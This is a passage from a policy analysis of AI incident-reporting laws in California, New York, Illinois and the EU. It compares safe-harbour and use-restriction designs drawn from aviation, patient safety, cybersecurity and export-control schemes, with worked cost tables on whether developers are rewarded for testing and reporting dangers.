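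All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Testing can weaken this defense, because a developer whose own test revealed a danger can't honestly deny it, while one that never tested might still believe its model is safe. The developer that never tested gains only a limited advantage, since its statement must also be reasonable, and a confident safety claim about a powerful, untested model is hard to justify.

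The sponsors of California's SB 53 included the advocacy group Encode Justice, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Critics of such laws argue that the evidence of danger is too limited to justify regulation and that regulation could hold back innovation. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law.

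### How European fines treat a developer that reports

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." This category normally starts at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. They must also evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

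The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must analyze the root cause, so a developer can't comply by sending a bare notice without investigating.

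OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the act.

The act treats self-reporting differently depending on who sets the fine. Under Article 99, national authorities fine companies for most violations involving AI systems, such as breaches of the rules on high-risk hiring software. When setting a fine, they must consider how they learned of the violation, in particular whether the company notified them. This resembles credit for self-disclosure but guarantees no particular discount.

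Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose AI models. The article doesn't expressly entitle a developer to a lower fine for reporting its own violation. But in setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. A developer that reports on time can therefore argue that it kept its commitments and helped end the violation sooner.

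The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Even a 2% chance of a fine that large has an expected cost of €12 million, so failing to report is much riskier than under the state laws. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen.

The act requires officials who receive the reports to protect confidential information and trade secrets, but they can still use a report to investigate the developer.

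### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. The act doesn't protect them if they go to the press.

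If a developer punishes such an employee, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive that report.

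Other employees in California are protected when they report a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. But the new provisions don't cover an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that doesn't break the law. They also don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill in September 2025, although outside testers are often well placed to see a dangerous result.

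Illinois adopted nearly the same protections. New York's RAISE Act contains none, but the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, companies that signed the code have promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen add that, starting in August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law also have enforceable protection.

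None of these laws offers employees payment for information, but they make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, because an employee who has a test report has less to fear from passing it on.

### Offers of protection in exchange for openness

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed the RISE Act of 2025, which would protect AI developers from civil suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer makes a mistake while using their product for a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical descriptions of the model and its intended behavior, and explain its known limits to the professionals who use it. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

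Supporters argue that professionals can judge a tool properly only if they know how it works, and that clear liability rules encourage developers to explain it. Critics object that the bill would leave doctors and their insurers to pay for faults they did not create and could not detect. A developer could also keep its information secret and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

The bill would reward developers more for disclosing failures than for looking for them. A developer that discovered a new and material way for its model to fail would have 30 days to update its documents, or lose protection for harm that followed. A developer that never discovered the failure would have nothing to update and would keep its protection, unless its ignorance amounted to recklessness. The bill also offers no protection for the disasters that the state laws address, such as an attack with a biological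 weapon, because no professional is serving a client in those cases.

As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general license private organizations to set safety standards and certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have rewarded looking for safety problems more directly than the RISE Act, since a developer would have had to submit to outside scrutiny before any harm occurred to get the defense.

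Supporters expected expert bodies to update their standards faster than a legislature could. Opponents feared that the certifiers would compete for developers' fees by being lenient, and that victims would lose their claims as a result. SB 813 became law in September 2026 after more than a year in the legislature. The defense was part of the 2025 proposal, and a developer can rely on it only if the signed text grants it.

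Federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law, would relieve developers in another way. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to act, or a court would have to find a conflict with existing federal law.

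The case for preemption is that developers face too many different rules. One incident could require a report to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as another unique state standard. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois made the opposite case when he signed SB 315 in July 2026, saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

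Each of these states lets a developer meet its incident reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois will accept a standard only if it also requires independent audits. A federal law that canceled the state rules without replacing them would end both the duty to report and the exemptions from public records requests. Unless that law also covered private lawsuits, developers would still face most of the liability that makes reporting risky.

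### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

A duty to report can, on its own, discourage developers from looking for incidents, because it adds a cost only for those that know about one. Suppose a developer's agents have caused a reportable incident that its staff could find by reviewing activity logs. Without the duty, the developer expects to pay $1 million if it never looks, $2 million if it finds the incident and stays silent, and $3 million if it reports. The duty adds a 50% chance of $3 million in fines, the combined maximum for a first violation in the three states, if the developer finds the incident and stays silent.

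| Rules | Never looks | Finds it and stays silent | Finds it and reports | Effect of finding it, with the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $1m | $2m | $3m | Costs $1m |
| Duty to report | $1m | $3.5m | $3m | Costs $2m |
| Duty to report, and an 80% chance of $3m in fines for not looking | $3.4m | $3.5m | $3m | Saves $0.4m |

The duty to report gives a developer that knows about an incident a reason to report it, but it also doubles the penalty for knowing. A developer benefits from looking for incidents only if it is also penalized for not knowing about them.

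Under the state laws, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and each state can fine the developer for not following it. If a developer commits in its framework to regular log reviews, skipping them is a violation. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The auditor must describe any material departures from the requirements, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. California's July 2025 bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

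A developer can still reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its framework. California's law sets no standard for testing and requires a developer only to describe its approach. New York requires a detailed account of how the developer handles each topic, which leaves less room for vague promises. Even in Illinois, where an auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, the auditor doesn't check whether the framework called for the right tests.

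The EU goes further by requiring developers covered by Article 55 to evaluate their models, so they can't lawfully avoid a dangerous finding by declining to test. They still have some choice over which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. The EU's code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where appropriate, access to a version with minimal safeguards. It also generally calls for independent outside evaluators.

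## How could a reward for reporting dangerous AI findings be designed?

A developer that has broken no law gains nothing from a promise not to prosecute, so a reward for reporting a dangerous finding has to reduce the developer's other risks. One way is a use restriction, which bars officials or plaintiffs from using a report's information against the party that sent it. Aviation, health care and cybersecurity have tried versions of this. Export and sanctions regulators instead reduce fines for companies that report their own violations.

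### Aviation

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and anyone else can use it to report a mistake or a hazard, such as a near collision. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines or pilots.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA stamps the strip of the form that names the reporter, returns it to them as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes other identifying details, tells the FAA about urgent hazards and publishes what it learns. The FAA promises not to use the report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement.

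The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source. It can then record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

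Because of the words "should have known," a pilot can't gain time by failing to check. The American state laws on AI incidents have no such rule.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects a pilot who reports a close call but not one who reports a crash, because NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports and revealed hazards that no other source had. But the people who report usually witnessed the event, so the total shows that protection can persuade people to share what they know, but not that it makes anyone search for problems.

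The model has also failed in the rail industry. American rail regulators copied it, again with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective.

The FAA has a separate program for companies, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The agency waives its civil fine if an airline, repair station or manufacturer reports an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. The program doesn't cover violations that cast doubt on the company's fitness to operate.

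In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported through this program that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 jets. An FAA supervisor then let the airline keep flying those jets, for more than 1,400 flights. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million the next year. A reward for reporting can therefore fail if nobody checks that the company has fixed the problem.

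### Patient safety

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals analyze their errors without creating evidence for lawsuits. A hospital sends its analysis to a patient safety organization, a body listed by the federal health department that collects such reports and advises hospitals. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analysis or use it in court. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case, but only after reviewing it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

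The privilege doesn't cover medical records or other documents that the hospital keeps separately. If a surgeon operates on the wrong knee, the patient can obtain the chart and question the surgeon, but can't obtain the hospital's protected study of how the mistake happened. The act rewards looking for mistakes more directly than ASRS does, because it protects the records a hospital creates when it looks for them.

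State courts have limited this protection. Kentucky's supreme court ruled in 2014, and Florida's in 2017, that hospitals couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold incident records that state law required. A similar privilege in an AI law could be limited in the same way, because a court might decide that it doesn't cover documents prepared for the incident reports California requires.

In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't order the reports' release. This is weak evidence of what a company's lawyers would advise, because the survey measured what individuals said they would do.

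Wei and Heim also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that requires reports only after a death or injury will miss most of the useful information.

### Cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical details of attacks, such as the internet addresses that hackers use. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists three main protections. The government can't release the information under public records law, the company's liability for sharing it is limited, and the company doesn't waive legal privilege. The Act thus gives companies much of the selective waiver that most federal appeals courts have refused to create.

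The act also limits how regulators can use shared information and protects companies that monitor their systems for attacks, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. Companies therefore get some protection when they look for attacks as well as when they report them.

But the liability protection covers the monitoring and sharing, not the harm from the attack. If a bank finds malicious software on its servers and shares a sample as the act allows, nobody can sue it for sharing. Customers whose money was stolen can still sue over the weak security that let the software in.

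The act's future is uncertain. It lapsed when its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and Congress then revived it through a series of short extensions, the latest of which runs until December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support a provision in the House's defense bill that would extend the act through 2035. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) lists banks and utilities among the industries asking for this. In the Senate, Rand Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

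These short renewals make it hard for companies to plan, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). When Congress first revived the act for about two months, Cybersecurity Dive reported that businesses that had stopped sharing might be unwilling to resume. Temporary protection for AI reports could have the same problem.

### Exports and sanctions

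The Treasury and Commerce Departments enforce American sanctions and export controls. Their penalty guidelines generally cut the starting penalty by at least half when a company voluntarily discloses a violation. For an egregious sanctions violation involving a $10 million sale, the usual starting penalty could be twice the value of the sale, or $20 million, and disclosure would reduce it to $10 million.

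The discount is predictable, and Extreme Networks received it from the Treasury even though prosecutors decided it had reported too late. But because the discount only halves the penalty, it appeals only to companies that think they have at least a 50% chance of getting caught.

In 2023 the Commerce Department announced that deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation would count against a company. This gives companies another reason to report violations they know about, but it doesn't cover companies that never looked for any.

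| Scheme | Reward for reporting | What remains exposed | Does it reward looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | No use in enforcement, and often no penalty | Crimes, accidents and evidence from other sources | Very little |
| FAA company program | No civil fine | Private lawsuits | Only indirectly |
| Patient safety privilege | Plaintiffs can't obtain the analysis | Medical records and other separate evidence | Yes |
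| 2015 cyber act | No liability for sharing, and limits on regulatory use | Lawsuits over the attack itself | Partly, by protecting monitoring |
| Export and sanctions policies | Starting penalty cut by at least half | The rest of the penalty, and private lawsuits | Only indirectly |

### Proposals for AI

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report dangerous capabilities, safety test results, incidents and near misses to governments. Outside experts and other developers would receive information about risks and safeguards, but not about how a model was built. A developer would have to contribute reports to receive its competitors' reports, which would give it a reason to join beyond avoiding penalties.

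Kolt and colleagues recognize the knowledge penalty, warning that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They propose a safe harbor, which would protect developers from legal liability arising from their participation, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

If "arising from participation" is read narrowly, the safe harbor would protect only the act of sharing, as the 2015 cyber act does. A broader reading would also protect the developer from claims over the danger it reported, which would be worth far more to the developer and cost victims far more. Kolt and colleagues suggest environmental and financial regulation as models but don't settle this question. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, for example, reduces fines but doesn't block private lawsuits.

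In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) focus on what happens after a report. They want Congress to create a government coordinator that receives evidence of dangerous capabilities and passes it to agencies able to respond. In one of their scenarios, researchers discover that an AI tool for biological design can help produce dangerous viruses. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts defense and health agencies. A government laboratory checks the finding, agencies may ask the developer to restrict access, and companies that make DNA improve their screening of orders.

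Reporting a dangerous finding could help even if the developer can't fully fix its model, because others can prepare for the danger. War on the Rocks argues that biology, unlike cybersecurity, has no established channel for government and industry to share such information.

O'Brien and colleagues would base the law on the 2015 cyber act and protect companies from regulatory liability, leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. But they would also bring in the Justice Department when criminal proceedings might follow. Their working group on deception and manipulation would include part of the Federal Trade Commission, which has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Before sending test results to such a group, a developer would want a firm rule on what each agency could do with them.

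Wei and Heim examined nine industries and concluded that one reporting system rarely works well for both learning and punishment. People are reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. This is a reason to have an agency that isn't a regulator collect AI reports, as NASA does for aviation. O'Brien and colleagues considered the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) for this role, partly because its parent agency isn't a regulator.

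Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete intensely and guard their technical information, their products can cause harm in many industries, and close cooperation with regulators could let companies influence the rules. They add that labor unions help run another of the FAA's reporting programs, but AI companies have almost no unions.

A report can also create risks for other developers, because the same flaw may affect several companies' models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a center that would send each report to the companies able to fix the flaw. The center would address the danger of publishing a flaw too early, but not the reporting developer's legal exposure.

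### Four designs compared

The table applies four designs to the earlier example. The company in that example expects to pay $14 million if it never finds its offense, $28.5 million if it finds the offense and stays silent, and $25 million if it reports the offense and receives a declination. A hazard-reporting scheme might exclude crimes such as this one, but the same reasoning applies to any finding that increases a company's legal risk.

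| Design | Never finds it | Finds it and stays silent | Finds it and reports | Effect of finding it, with the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discount, already at its maximum | $14m | $28.5m | $25m | Costs $11m |
| Safe harbor from lawsuits | $14m | $28.5m | $15m | Costs $1m |
| Broad use restriction | $14m | $28.5m | $14m | No change |
| Duty to test, with an 80% chance of a $15m fine for not testing | $26m | $28.5m | $25m | Saves $1m |

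A fine discount can't improve on the $25 million, which already includes no criminal fine, so the $11 million reason not to look remains.

The safe harbor removes the $10 million in follow-on claims, which gives a company that finds the offense a much stronger reason to report it. But victims lose that money, and the company is still slightly better off not knowing.

Under the table's assumptions for the use restriction, the company sends a short report to a neutral body, and neither the report nor the records of its search can count against it. The authorities can still discover the offense independently, so the company again faces a 10% chance of paying $140 million. This removes the knowledge penalty but doesn't make searching profitable. If the search costs anything, the company needs another reason to do it, such as stopping a continuing harm.

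The restriction's effect depends heavily on its scope. If it covers the report but not the test logs and emails behind it, the company still expects to pay up to $28.5 million and would do better to seek a declination. If the company thinks there is an even chance that a court will enforce a restriction covering the logs and emails too, its expected cost is about $21.3 million, and it still prefers not to look.

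Enforcing the duty to test takes a much smaller fine than the earlier penalty for offenders that had not searched, because an auditor can detect skipped tests without having to find an offense.

The fine can be smaller still if most companies have nothing to find. Suppose one company in five has committed the offense. A search then adds an average of $2.2 million to a company's legal costs, a fifth of $11 million, so searching is worthwhile if the expected fine exceeds $2.2 million plus the cost of the test. If the test were free and the chance of detection were 80%, the fine itself would have to exceed $2.75 million.

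The duty to test doesn't change the choice between reporting and silence. The company in the example reports because reporting costs $25 million and silence costs $28.5 million. If reporting cost $35 million, the duty could still make the company test, but the company would keep the result to itself.

Combining the duty to test with a broad use restriction solves more of the problem than either alone. Under the restriction, a company loses nothing by finding the offense, so the expected fine for not testing has to exceed only the cost of the test. Regulators would still have to make sure the test was serious.

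### Applying a use restriction to a dangerous model

In the earlier example of a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the developer expected to pay $20 million in damages if it never tested for the danger and $30 million if it did.

Suppose safeguards costing $8 million would halve the chance of a disaster. A developer that tested and added them would expect to pay $15 million in damages, or $23 million including the safeguards. Not testing costs only $20 million, so the developer doesn't test or add the safeguards.

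If the victims can't use the test result to increase their damages, the total falls to $18 million, and testing saves the developer money if it costs less than $2 million. Victims of a disaster would still receive $1 billion, the same as from a developer that never tested, and a disaster would be half as likely.

This assumes that the developer owes the $1 billion whether or not it was at fault. If victims have to prove negligence, whether they receive anything may depend on the test result, and a use restriction could make them lose the entire claim.

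### Objections and possible answers

A developer could learn that its model is dangerous, report it, and release the model anyway, still protected by the report. ASRS partly addresses this problem by excluding deliberate violations, and the FAA's company program does so by requiring the company to stop the violation at once. An AI law could likewise end the protection if a developer released a model without reasonable safeguards. But this condition would make testing less attractive to a developer that fears it couldn't afford the fix.

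Protection could also attract a flood of trivial reports. O'Brien and colleagues point to the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. They expect vague definitions to make this worse, because companies will report anything they might be liable for omitting. Vague definitions can also reduce reporting if companies aren't sure the protection applies.

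O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an office with 15 staff and an annual budget of $8 million could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They assumed that five to ten leading developers would test several capabilities about every three months. The estimate dates from 2024 and may now be too low, since California says OpenAI alone described more than 80 incidents to the state's investigators. Even so, the cost is small compared with the harm that one serious warning might prevent.

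For victims, the main objection to a privilege is the loss of evidence. Supporters can reply that the evidence wouldn't exist if companies were too afraid to look for it. But that is true only of searches that the privilege encourages, and a developer that would have tested anyway gains a way to hide the result.

The patient safety act handles this by protecting the hospital's analysis but not the medical record. That distinction is harder to apply to AI because a medical record exists whether or not the hospital studies the error, while a safety test result exists only if the developer runs the test. Legislators could leave agents' activity logs open to victims and protect only new tests and analysis. They could also limit the protection to punitive damages, so test results could still help victims prove negligence and recover compensation.

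Leaving all records open could also hurt victims. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may keep fewer records if they fear that incident reports will be used in lawsuits. Victims would then have fewer documents to obtain, even with a right to them.

Protected reports may also keep the public from learning about dangers. ASRS reduces this problem by publishing its findings without names. Removing names would be less effective at hiding an AI company's identity, because only a few companies build the most powerful models and readers may recognize one from the details of a test. Kolt and colleagues accept that anonymity won't always work, and would let trusted government agencies know which developer sent each report.

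Reporting to enforcement agencies can also prevent harm. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states excused companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data even when the thieves had also stolen the key. Closing that loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by 13.1%.

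These results support using separate channels for different kinds of AI reports. Developers could send test results and near misses to a neutral body, with limits on how the information can be used, and report incidents that caused serious harm to an agency that can punish developers. The neutral body could publish the number and type of reports it receives, along with the fixes, without giving plaintiffs the test results.
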